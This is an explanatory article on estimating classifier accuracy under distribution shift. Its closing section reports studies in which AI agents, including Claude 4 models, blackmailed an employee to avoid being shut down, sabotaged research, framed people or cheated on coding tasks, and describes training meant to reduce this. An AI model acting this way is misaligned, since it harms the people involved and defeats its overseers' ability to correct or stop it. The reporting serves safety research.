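A held-out accuracy of 95% has a probit of 1.645. The line maps this to a probit of 1.205, which is an accuracy of 88.6%. A line fitted instead to the true accuracies, which an evaluator would not have, gives 87.9%.

Where the relationship held, Baek and colleagues estimated accuracy to within 2 percentage points on average. The relationship failed on Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from different hospitals, and iWildCam, which contains wildlife camera photographs from different places. On both, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line, so an evaluator who sees scattered agreement has a reason to distrust the estimate.

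Even a straight agreement line can give a wrong estimate of accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, another set of new images, the agreement and accuracy lines both fitted the data almost perfectly but had somewhat different slopes. For a model with a held-out accuracy of 95%, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. The match between the lines has been observed in neural networks but not fully explained. In other families of model, such as random forests, agreement sometimes followed a different line from accuracy. The method also needs a varied collection of models for the same task, and many evaluators have only one model.

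### Correcting for distance

Confidence-based estimators tend to overestimate accuracy on natural shifts, partly because classifiers can be confident about images unlike any in their training data. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, therefore added a distance check to ATC:

1. Take the embedding of each deployment image from the last layer before the decision, and average its distances to the 25 nearest training images.
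2. Set a distance threshold that 99% of held-out images fall below.
3. Count a prediction as correct only if its confidence is above the ATC threshold and its distance is below the distance threshold.

In the example with ten images, ATC counted six predictions as correct. If one of those six images were too far from the training data, the estimate would fall from 60% to 50%. The team's preferred version sets a separate distance threshold for each class, because some classes form tighter clusters than others.

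They tested the method on 18 to 259 models per task. The method reduced ATC's estimation error by a median of 30% across the tasks, or 13% when ATC already had a separate confidence threshold for each class. The table shows some of the results with one confidence threshold for all classes and a separate distance threshold for each class.

| Shift | ATC | ATC with distance check |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs to sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 6.1 | 3.3 |
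| Tissue images stained differently (Camelyon17) | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| New kinds of animal (Living-17) | 18.0 | 14.5 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 | 16.0 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places (iWildCam) | 7.2 | 9.1 |

The check made the estimates worse on iWildCam, where the held-out data lacked some of the 182 classes, so the distance thresholds were poor. The check also improved estimates based on agreement between two models, reducing their error by a median of 13%. Nearest-neighbour distance worked better overall than Mahalanobis distance.

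These results show that distance can add useful information to confidence, but they are weaker evidence that the distant images were the misclassified ones. The distance check can only lower an estimate, and ATC's estimates were often too high, so discarding confident predictions at random might also have helped. A map of one network's embeddings for Camelyon17 provides more direct evidence. The network misclassified most of the deployment images in a region with few held-out images.

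The check counts every distant image as an error, which can make the estimate far too low. In the radar experiments, a similar rule would have estimated one network's accuracy on the noise-free images at no more than 34%, when it was 98%. Roschewitz and Glocker acknowledge that their method can be too pessimistic under extreme shifts, but argue that an unnecessary audit is better than false confidence.

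### Estimators from 2026

Researchers have recently tried mainly to correct particular weaknesses of ATC and DoC. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses class imbalance, which is common in medicine. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 held-out skin lesions as harmless, with an average confidence of 98% and an accuracy of 96%, and the other 100 as cancer, with an average confidence of 42% and an accuracy of 60%. Its overall confidence and accuracy are both 92.4%, so it seems perfectly calibrated. But if it labels half of the lesions at a new clinic as cancer, and the confidence and accuracy of each kind of prediction stay the same, its average confidence will be 70% and its accuracy 78%.

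Their tool, MOVAL, avoids this by adjusting confidence separately for each predicted class. It then averages the results from several measures of confidence. The team tested it on imbalanced versions of CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 with 95 kinds of image corruption each, and on skin lesions from seven collections that the model had not seen. The average estimation error was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method they tested. Most of the gain came from the separate adjustments, since adding only these to the best existing method gives an average error of about 3.2 points, calculated from the published results for each dataset.

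MOVAL also estimates measures other than accuracy. This matters for rare diseases, because a model that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate if 1% of people are sick. These estimates had much larger errors than the accuracy estimates, averaging 15.8 points for *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that the model finds, and 24.1 points for *precision*, the share of its positive results that are correct. MOVAL did better at estimating how well models outlined organs and lesions in medical scans, with roughly half the error of the best existing method.

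In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to rely less on the evaluated model's own confidence. Their method, FRAP, also uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. It rescales CLIP's class probabilities to resemble those of the evaluated model, then mixes the two, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It scores each image by how well the evaluated model's probabilities match the mixture, then applies a threshold as ATC does. The method assumes that CLIP remains informative where the evaluated model fails.

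Its closest competitor was COTT, a version of *confidence optimal transport* that also uses a threshold. Optimal transport compares the model's predicted probabilities in deployment with the class frequencies in training. For example, if half of all training images are cats but the model gives "cat" an average probability of 70% in deployment, at least 20 of those 70 percentage points went to images that are not cats, provided the class frequencies have not changed.

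The FRAP paper has the broadest comparison on shared tests, with 18 groups of shifted images. The second column below averages the paper's results for the four groups in which each class contained new kinds of animal or object.

| Estimator | Error on all 18 groups | Error on new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| COTT | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| ATC, using the highest probability | 8.5 | 10.4 |
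| DoC | 12.7 | 20.8 |
| Importance weighting | 13.8 | 22.6 |
| Agreement between two models | 14.9 | 18.4 |

FRAP's lead over COTT is small, and FRAP had the lowest error in only 6 of the 18 groups. Its advantage over ATC doesn't come entirely from the information in CLIP's output, because replacing that output with random probabilities gave an average error of 8.1, still slightly below ATC's. Treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave an error of 10.3, so the mixture was better than CLIP alone.

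*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) again uses regression on distances. Its system, MetaEvaluator, combines Fréchet distance with two other distances and is trained on a pool of reference models and about 30,000 shifted datasets, many made with generative AI. To evaluate a new model, MetaEvaluator keeps the shared regression and adjusts a short list of numbers describing that model, using the model's known accuracy on labelled shifted data. It can then estimate the model's accuracy on the unlabelled target dataset.

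On the paper's own image tests, MetaEvaluator had an error of 3.8 points, compared with 11.8 for Deng and Zheng's method, 16.6 for DoC and 17.5 for ATC. Its error was 3.7 points for language models that turn questions into database queries. MetaEvaluator has an advantage over ATC because it learns from labelled shifted data. But averaging a new model's accuracy on the most similar labelled datasets gave an error of about 10 points, so the learned regression also reduced the error. The result suggests that distances can be useful if the regression is trained on enough kinds of shift. Pham and colleagues did not compare MetaEvaluator with FRAP, COTT or the distance check.

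Estimation errors from different papers are not directly comparable, even for the same method on datasets with the same name. The table shows ATC's error in three papers.

| Shift | Garg and colleagues | Roschewitz and Glocker | Li, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR10 images | 4.3 | 1.2 | 14.1 |
| New kinds of animal (Living-17) | 14.5 | 18.0 | 11.1 |
| Handwritten digits to other digits | 2.4 | 49.5 | 10.3 |

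Part of the difference on digits comes from the test data. Roschewitz and Glocker used only house numbers, while Garg and colleagues also included two easier sets of handwritten digits. The FRAP tests included models saved at different stages of training, which may behave differently from finished ones. MetaEvaluator's 3.8 is therefore not evidence that it is better than FRAP, which averaged 6.5.

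### Shifts that still cause large errors

The main weakness of the earlier estimators was new kinds of object within a familiar class. FRAP and COTT reduced the error on these to about 6 points, but FRAP may have done well partly because CLIP's web training data included many of the "new" animals and objects. CLIP would not have this advantage with a rare disease or a new industrial defect. Even on digits, FRAP's error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for DoC, and the paper links such failures to the limits of the second model.

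The estimators can also fail when the style of the images changes. When Roschewitz and Glocker trained classifiers on photographs and tested them on paintings, cartoons and sketches, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 46 points. The distance check reduced this error to 26 points, and optimal transport reduced it to 13. Confidence is a particularly poor guide on ImageNet-A, because its photographs were chosen for being ones that classifiers get wrong. The errors there were 27 points for ATC, 18 with the distance check and 32 for optimal transport.

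Large changes in class frequencies also make accuracy hard to estimate. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested estimators on deployment data that contained only the two rarest of ten training classes. Adjusting for each class separately reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which would still be too large for most decisions. Optimal transport would also be unreliable here, because it assumes that class frequencies stay the same.

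Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend MOVAL mainly for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner. They warn against relying on it when the patient population or the meaning of the labels changes, and suggest labelling a small sample if the shift may be severe. Even a very small random sample can estimate accuracy about as well as these methods. If the true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 25 labelled deployment images has an average error of about 6.4 points, close to FRAP's average error across its 18 groups. With 100 labels, the average error is about 3.2 points, whatever the kind of shift.

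## What can the inputs alone not reveal?

Every method of estimating accuracy without labels has to assume something about the shift, because a model's accuracy on the same deployment inputs can be very different depending on the correct labels. An evaluator can sometimes choose between the possibilities by finding out what caused the shift. Treating every input far from the training data as a likely error is also an assumption that can be wrong.

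### One set of inputs, three accuracies

Suppose a clinic's model predicts influenza if a patient has a cough and no influenza otherwise. The training data has 1,000 patients. Of the 100 with influenza, 80 coughed, and of the 900 without it, 90 coughed. The model's accuracy on these patients is 89%.

Later, the share of patients with a cough rises from 17% to 38%, and the clinic does not yet know who has influenza. Here are three possible explanations:

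- Another clinic has started sending over its coughing patients, and a cough indicates influenza as often as before. This is covariate shift.
- Influenza season has begun, and 40% of patients now have the disease. Sick and healthy patients cough as often as before, so this is label shift.
- Smoke from a wildfire is making healthy people cough. Influenza is no more common than before, but a cough now indicates it much less often. This is a concept shift.

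The table shows what each explanation implies for 1,000 patients.

| Situation | Cough, influenza | Cough, no influenza | No cough, influenza | No cough, no influenza | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 80 | 90 | 20 | 810 | 89% |
| Referrals | 179 | 201 | 15 | 605 | 78% |
| Influenza season | 320 | 60 | 80 | 540 | 86% |
| Smoke | 80 | 300 | 20 | 600 | 68% |

A method that works without deployment labels receives the model, the training data and the new inputs. All of these are the same in the three situations, so the method must give the same estimate each time. An estimate of 77% would be 9 points too low in influenza season and 9 points too high during the fire. Any other estimate would be off by more than 9 points in at least one of them.

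The same proof works for any model and any data. Two worlds can have the same training distribution and the same deployment inputs, but different right answers for those inputs. If the model's accuracy is a in one world and b in the other, any estimate based only on what the two worlds share is wrong by at least half the difference between a and b in at least one of them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies this argument to methods that output a set of possible labels, including methods that make random choices. More unlabelled data doesn't help. With data from a million more patients, the clinic could measure the 38% cough rate more precisely, but it still wouldn't know why those patients cough.

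### Which assumptions are enough?

Suppose an evaluator knows the training distribution and the distribution of deployment inputs perfectly. According to Garg and colleagues, the evaluator can then work out the accuracy of any classifier if and only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift determine Q(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input in deployment.

If there is only one possibility, the evaluator can calculate the accuracy directly. If two possibilities, A and B, remain, the evaluator can't determine the accuracy of every classifier. For two classes, 0 and 1, one example is a classifier that predicts 0 wherever A makes class 1 more likely than B does, and 1 wherever A makes it less likely. This classifier is more likely to be wrong under A at every input where A and B differ, so its overall error is higher under A, and the evaluator can't tell which error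 is right. Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the deployment data.

This result covers methods that must work for every classifier. For a single model, changes in the right answers can leave accuracy the same, for example by making the model wrong on 3% of inputs and right on another 3%. An estimate of the model's accuracy can therefore be correct even if the right answer to each input is unknown, but it then depends on an assumption about the model's errors.

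Covariate shift meets the condition as long as every deployment input lies within the support of the training distribution, because Q(y | x) is the same as in training. Label shift meets it because the evaluator can solve for the class frequencies, as in the earlier medical test example. In the clinic, where 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones cough, if 38% of all patients cough, then 40% are sick. This works only if the distribution of inputs differs between classes. If 10% of each group coughed, the inputs would contain no information about how many patients are sick.

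The inputs can sometimes rule out an assumption. Under label shift, the share of patients who cough must be between 10% and 80%, so a share of 90% would show that something else had changed. But a share of 38% fits all three explanations.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the conflict between covariate shift and label shift with two classes that each follow a bell curve. The two assumptions imply different errors for some classifiers, which is enough to show that no method works for every shift. Garg and colleagues state that the errors differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. The errors are equal by symmetry if the classes are equally common in training and the classifier's boundary is halfway between them.

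*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a broader assumption that includes both covariate shift and label shift. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose another, *sparse joint shift*, in which the classes and a few features can change together, while the other features keep the same distribution within each combination of class and shifted features. In their example, the share of customers who cancel a service rises in some states and falls in others, but customers with the same state and outcome look the same as before. We can then estimate how many customers in each state are cancelling from the other features, if those differ enough between customers who cancel and customers who stay. The guarantee that this works can fail if more than half of the features may have shifted. On real datasets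 with natural shifts, the method reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

An evaluator who can't justify an exact assumption can calculate a range. Suppose the clinic assumes that the probability of influenza has changed by at most 5 percentage points, both for patients with a cough and for patients without one. The model's accuracy is then within 5 points of the covariate-shift estimate, or between about 73% and 83%. Its accuracy during influenza season and during the smoke falls outside this range, because both changed the probability of influenza given a cough by more than 5 points.

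### Less listening or a broken join?

Leest and colleagues show how harmful a wrong assumption can be with their example of a model that predicts which subscribers will cancel a music-streaming service. Recorded listening could fall because people are listening less or because of a failed *join*, the database operation that matches users to their listening records.

The team simulated both causes using real subscription data. For the change in behaviour, they sampled more users with low activity. For the failed join, they set the activity of a random half of the users to zero. They then used importance weighting and a version of optimal transport separately to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. The optimal transport method pairs each current user with a labelled earlier user, keeps the pairs as similar as possible overall,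 and copies the earlier user's label. The table shows each method's average error over 30 samples.

| Cause of the change | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

An example shows why each method works for only one cause. Suppose 200 of 1,000 earlier subscribers had zero activity. Of those 200, 60% cancelled, compared with 5% of the other 800. The model predicts that everyone with zero activity will cancel. Now 600 of 1,000 records show zero activity.

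If people have really stopped listening, about 360 of those 600 will cancel, and the model's F1 score is 0.73. If a failed join has wiped half the records, the 600 consist of the 200 inactive users and 400 active ones. Only about 140 of them will cancel, and F1 is 0.37.

Importance weighting estimates 0.73 in both cases because it assumes that users with a recorded zero still have a 60% risk. Optimal transport estimates 0.37 in both cases because it assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes have not. It moves 400 active users to zero and keeps their labels, so total cancellations stay at 160. When both causes were present in the team's experiment, assuming no change gave the smallest error, probably because the two effects partly offset each other.

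Records of how the data pipeline ran can separate the two causes. Many systems already log whether each join succeeded, when they last updated a table and which version of the software calculated a feature. Leest and colleagues use these logs to recreate the current conditions on labelled data:

1. Compare the logs for the two periods, for example to find how much more often the join now fails.
2. Introduce the same fault into the same share of the labelled users' records.
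3. Reweight the labelled users to match the current ones, using only data that the fault did not affect, such as age and country.
4. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known labels.

With simulated missing data in the subscription dataset, the combined method estimated accuracy with an average error of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting, 6.3 for optimal transport and 13.5 for assuming no change. Across twelve other prediction tasks, the average errors were 1.7, 2.6, 5.8 and 3.4 points, in the same order. However, for the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing data, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error than the combined method.

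The same approach can estimate how much repairing one fault would help, by removing that fault and leaving the others in place. In a simulated 12-week case, the failed join affected many users in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a faulty list of payment types would have helped most. In week 12, updating an out-of-date table of listening activity would have lowered F1.

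These results assume that engineers have identified each simulated fault correctly. The logs also don't record changes in the outside world. In week 8, the share of subscribers who cancelled nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show the fall. The team did not establish the cause.

### Splitting a drop in performance after the fact

Once some deployment labels are available, an evaluator can measure how much of a drop in performance came from changes in the inputs and how much from changes in the correct answers. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this by comparing errors on the kinds of input that both distributions share. An evaluator can't compare the old and new answers for an input that occurs in only one distribution.

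If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input in training and deployment, they define the shared distribution as:

s(x) proportional to p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is high where both densities are high, and near zero where either one is. For example, suppose a model predicts whether people have jobs:

| | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training data | 80% | 20% |
| Share of deployment data | 20% | 80% |
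| Error in training distribution | 10% | 30% |
| Error in deployment | 10% | 40% |

The overall error rises from 14% to 34%. The shared distribution is half younger and half older people, so the method divides the 20-point rise into three steps:

1. Move from the training mix to the shared mix, keeping the training error for each group. The error rises from 14% to 20%, so 6 points come from more of the inputs that were already difficult.
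2. Keep the shared mix, but switch to the deployment error for each group. The error rises to 25%, so 5 points come from changed answers.
3. Move from the shared mix to the deployment mix. The error rises to 34%, so 9 points come from inputs that are more common in deployment than in the shared mix, including any that are new.

Changed inputs therefore account for 15 points and changed answers for 5. The split depends partly on which mix of inputs the evaluator uses to compare the answers. If the evaluator used the deployment mix instead, inputs would account for 12 points and answers for 8. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of the shared distribution and found that their qualitative conclusions changed little.

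When the data has many features, the evaluator can reweight it with a domain classifier. Each training example gets a weight based on the probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment example gets a weight based on the probability that it came from training. The method can work with fewer deployment labels than retraining would take, but because it needs labels from both distributions, it can't forecast a performance drop before deployment labels exist.

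The split can help developers choose a remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education, and used it in Maryland, where its accuracy was 61% instead of 70%. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people with the same recorded features were not equally likely to have jobs in the two states. The method attributed much of the drop to changed answers. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

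Whether a shift counts as a concept shift depends on which features the data includes. When the data omits education, the right answer for the same input changes between states, but adding education turns much of that difference into a change in inputs.

In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, and the method attributed most of the drop to inputs that were rare or missing in training. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data merely overrepresented younger people, more of the drop came from familiar but difficult inputs, and reweighting that data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

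The method also helped explain why a popular remedy can fail. Cai and colleagues trained a satellite image classifier to produce similar embeddings for the training and deployment data. Compared with ordinary training, less of the accuracy drop came from changed embeddings, but much more came from changes in the correct answer for the same embedding, and deployment accuracy was no better. This supports Zhao's warning that making the two datasets look alike can remove information the model needs.

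### How often do the right answers change?

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study natural shifts in tabular data. Its collection, WhyShift, uses census and traffic records from different places and years. The study examined 169 pairs of training and deployment data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Changed answers accounted for most of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs, according to the detailed results, though the paper's introduction gives 80%.

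The table lists seven settings that the team selected to represent different amounts of change in the answers. The last column, R², shows how closely a straight line fits deployment accuracy plotted against held-out accuracy for many models.

| Prediction task | Training → deployment | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from changed answers | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
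| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The team deliberately created the last shift by changing the mix of ages within California. Held-out accuracy predicted deployment accuracy fairly well in the two settings where the shift was mainly in the inputs, but much less well in the others. Estimating accuracy from agreement between models depends on a linear relationship between held-out and deployment accuracy, so this method may be unreliable when the correct answers for the same inputs change.

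Liu and colleagues think that missing features are the main reason the right label for the same inputs changes in tabular data. A census record, for example, leaves out some things that affect a person's income, such as local economic conditions. A photograph usually contains all the information needed to label it, so its right label is less likely to change.

Later work supports this difference. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets and found that changed answers were more prevalent in tabular data, whereas changed inputs were more dominant in images. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revision that expanded the original study to eight datasets, still found that changed answers were the most common kind of shift. These papers share several researchers,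 so they are not fully independent evidence.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) got different results from another collection, 15 tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. It found a linear trend between accuracy on familiar and shifted data, and a strong link between the loss of accuracy and changes in class frequencies. This link doesn't show which kind of shift occurred, because class frequencies can change under covariate, label or concept shift. The share of accuracy drops caused by changed answers may also depend on which datasets researchers choose. Liu and colleagues examined several popular tests that compare groups by sex and race. In these tests, a model trained on one group did nearly as well on another group as a model trained for that second group.

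Researchers have tested most accuracy estimators on images, where covariate shift is often a reasonable assumption. The published results may therefore understate the estimators' errors for models that predict loan defaults, cancellations or income.

### Distant inputs with known answers

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake, by rejecting inputs whose answers the training data already determines. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, demonstrate this with a mathematical function:

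f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²)

Here x and y are the coordinates of a point, and the right answer is the value of f at that point. The function depends only on u = x² + y², the squared distance from the centre, and its values repeat whenever u increases by 2π, or about 6.28. The 1,200 training points were between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre, and the test points were between 2.2 and 4 units away.

A point 3 units from the centre has u = 9. Subtracting 2π gives 2.72, the value of u at a distance of 1.65, well inside the training region. The answer at 3 units is therefore the same as one in the training data. The table gives the full pattern.

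| Distance from centre | Value of u | Same answer as in the training region? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 to 2.70 | 4.84 to 7.28 | Not determined |
| 2.70 to 3.34 | 7.28 to 11.12 | Yes |
| 3.34 to 3.68 | 11.12 to 13.57 | Not determined |
| 3.68 to 4.00 | 13.57 to 16.00 | Yes |

The training data and the repeating pattern determined the answers to 56.3% of the test points. A detector based on nearest-neighbour distance rejected every test point, including these. It also tended to rank the points with determined answers as riskier than the others. They were an average of 1.16 units from the nearest training example, compared with 0.82 for the others, because the band next to the training region was not determined. Greater distance predicted that a point's answer was determined with an AUROC of 0.69.

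Six neural networks trained on the same data did badly on both groups. Their average error was 4.43 on the determined points and 4.21 on the others, although the function always stays between −1 and 1. The networks disagreed with each other by less than a quarter of their error, so their disagreement gave little warning of how wrong they were. For these networks, the distance detector correctly rejected the points. They had not learned the rule needed to compute the answers, even though the training data determined them.

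A program that searched through formulas did learn it. The program combined operations from a fixed list that included sine, and it found the exact formula. Its error on the determined points was about 10⁻¹⁶, the size of a computer's rounding errors. When the researchers removed sine from the list, the program returned a wrong formula without any warning, although a developer could have noticed that the formula fitted the training data poorly.

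The 56.3% therefore depends on the assumption that the pattern repeats. The training region covered only about 61% of one cycle, so the data alone couldn't show this. Another function could match every training example and take any values farther out, just as the clinic's inputs could match several explanations. With no assumption about the function, the data determines none of the distant answers. It determines 56.3% of them if the pattern repeats as described, and all of them if the formula the program found is exactly right.

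Nearest-neighbour distance relies on the assumption that the right answer changes slowly between nearby inputs. Ordinary neural networks have assumptions too. Rocha and colleagues cite a proof that the outputs of networks built from ReLUs approach straight lines far from their training data. With varied enough training data, such a network can learn a straight-line relationship that continues to hold far from that data, but it can't follow a sine wave indefinitely.

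A built-in assumption may help with only some kinds of unfamiliar input. In another experiment, networks had to predict 1 divided by a point's squared distance from the centre. One group received only each point's distance from the centre, so direction could not affect the output. These networks did as well on new directions as on familiar data, with errors of 0.046 and 0.049. At new distances, their error was 4.88, twice that of networks without the built-in assumption. A detector using the original coordinates could flag both kinds of point as unfamiliar, although only new distances caused these networks to fail.

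## Can gaps in training data explain or forecast how language models misbehave?

Developers train a chatbot in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. In *post-training*, developers train it to behave as an assistant, using a much smaller collection of conversations and tasks. If post-training leaves out some kind of situation, the model may behave in ways its developers did not intend when it meets that situation. Experiments from 2026 support this explanation for some misbehaviour. But in some of these experiments, training improved a model's behaviour on a test quite unlike the training data, and in others a model misbehaved on inputs very similar to its training data.

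### Blackmail by Claude 4 models

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published tests that put AI models in fictional scenarios as *agents*, which use tools such as email on their own. In one test, a model read emails showing that an employee was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee cancelled the shutdown.

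Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes:

- Training meant to make the models helpful and harmless accidentally rewarded this behaviour.
- Training for other skills had a bad side effect.
- Safety training had a gap, so the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how an AI might act.

The team concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for earlier models, which people used mostly for chat. They think that in the blackmail test, the models treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does.

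In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is some evidence that gaps in training data can explain misbehaviour. Safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, so it may have had less effect when the AI had a different name. The model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, so the name explains only part of the behaviour.

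The team also altered ordinary harmlessness chats by adding descriptions of tools and making the instructions at the start of each chat more varied and complex. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Behaviour on the agentic tests improved somewhat faster when the training mix included these altered chats. The reported improvement combines the effects of both changes, so we can't tell how much came from the tool descriptions.

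Another experiment used *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour gets a high score. If the scores for harmlessness had accidentally rewarded blackmail, more of this training should have made the problem worse, but behaviour kept improving. This is good evidence against an accidental reward, but not against the possibility that blackmail was a side effect of training other skills, because the experiment used only tasks that target harmlessness.

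These experiments show that better safety data reduces misbehaviour, but they don't prove that missing data caused the misbehaviour. The better data might instead counteract a harmful effect of other training.

### Better results from less similar data

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training on near-copies of the tests, which should be the best remedy if behaviour depends mainly on how far a situation is from the training data. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing system, and kept only those in which the AI declined. Training on these had a surprisingly small effect on the average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

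They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the responses, which discussed ethics more. This worked much better, and more of the same data helped further.

Finally, they tried a dataset that looked quite different from the tests. In it, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. For example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The model has no tools, and the dilemma is the user's rather than its own.

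| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Average misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| Near-copies with more ethical reasoning | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice matched the best result from training on near-copies, using about a twenty-eighth as much data. The model trained on the advice also did better than the models trained on near-copies in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the risk of relying on near-copies. Anthropic had trained it on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on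 such scenarios.

The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to follow Anthropic's *constitution*, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Both versions of the dataset had the same user questions, so they were equally close to the tests by any measure of distance between inputs. Kutasov and colleagues think the better responses worked because they explained why some actions are better than others.

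A distance account could still be right if the advice and the tests are similar in some way that affects the model's behavior. Herd, whose map of training coverage appeared earlier, suggested that the relevant dimensions may be very abstract. For example, advising an engineer and refusing to blackmail one both involve weighing a goal against the rules for pursuing it. But nobody measured that similarity before the experiment. Until someone can measure it in advance, the account can explain such a result afterwards but not forecast it.

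### Documents about well-behaved AI

Developers can also try to change how a model behaves by default in situations its safety training doesn't cover. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the training text was generated articles, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a tempting choice and behaves well. The team then gave the models multiple-choice questions about what an AI assistant should do in similar situations.

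The documents reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. They also reduced it from 40% to 6% on questions based on AI safety textbooks, for which the team had generated no documents. Documents about badly behaved AI had a smaller effect. They raised the share from 45% to 51% on the questions they matched, but left it at 40% on the textbook questions.

The textbook questions were still the same kind of test, with two actions to choose from. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the effect of the same documents on less similar tasks. OpenAI started with a pretrained model the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on documents about well-behaved AI and a second on documents about badly behaved AI, and used neither set for a third. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning.

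On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked as expected, but with smaller differences. On most of the chat tests, the model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on the agentic tests, which gave them opportunities to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding problems.

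The documents therefore had less effect on tests that were less like them, as a distance account would predict. That account does not explain why documents about bad behaviour sometimes improved behaviour. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make the model more alert to such failures, so it learns good behaviour more easily later, but says it has no good explanation.

Anthropic had more success in an experiment that differed from the previous one in several ways. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI. In the best case, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although most of the stories were not about blackmail or anything similar. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

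| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Content of documents | Fictional AIs choosing a good or bad action | Claude's constitution, and stories that often narrate a character's reasoning |
| Amount | About 340 million tokens | Up to about 350 million tokens |
| Later training | Reasoning tasks, with no safety training | General chats, followed in some runs by harmlessness training |
| Models | Similar to o4-mini | Claude models |

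The content of the documents and the later training are more likely to explain the different results than the amount of data, which was similar. Anthropic's documents described the character that the model would later play, and Anthropic's safety training could build on them. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears, because OpenAI's version of the blackmail test was one of the few tests where documents about good behaviour gave better results than documents about bad behaviour.

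### Accidental patterns in post-training data

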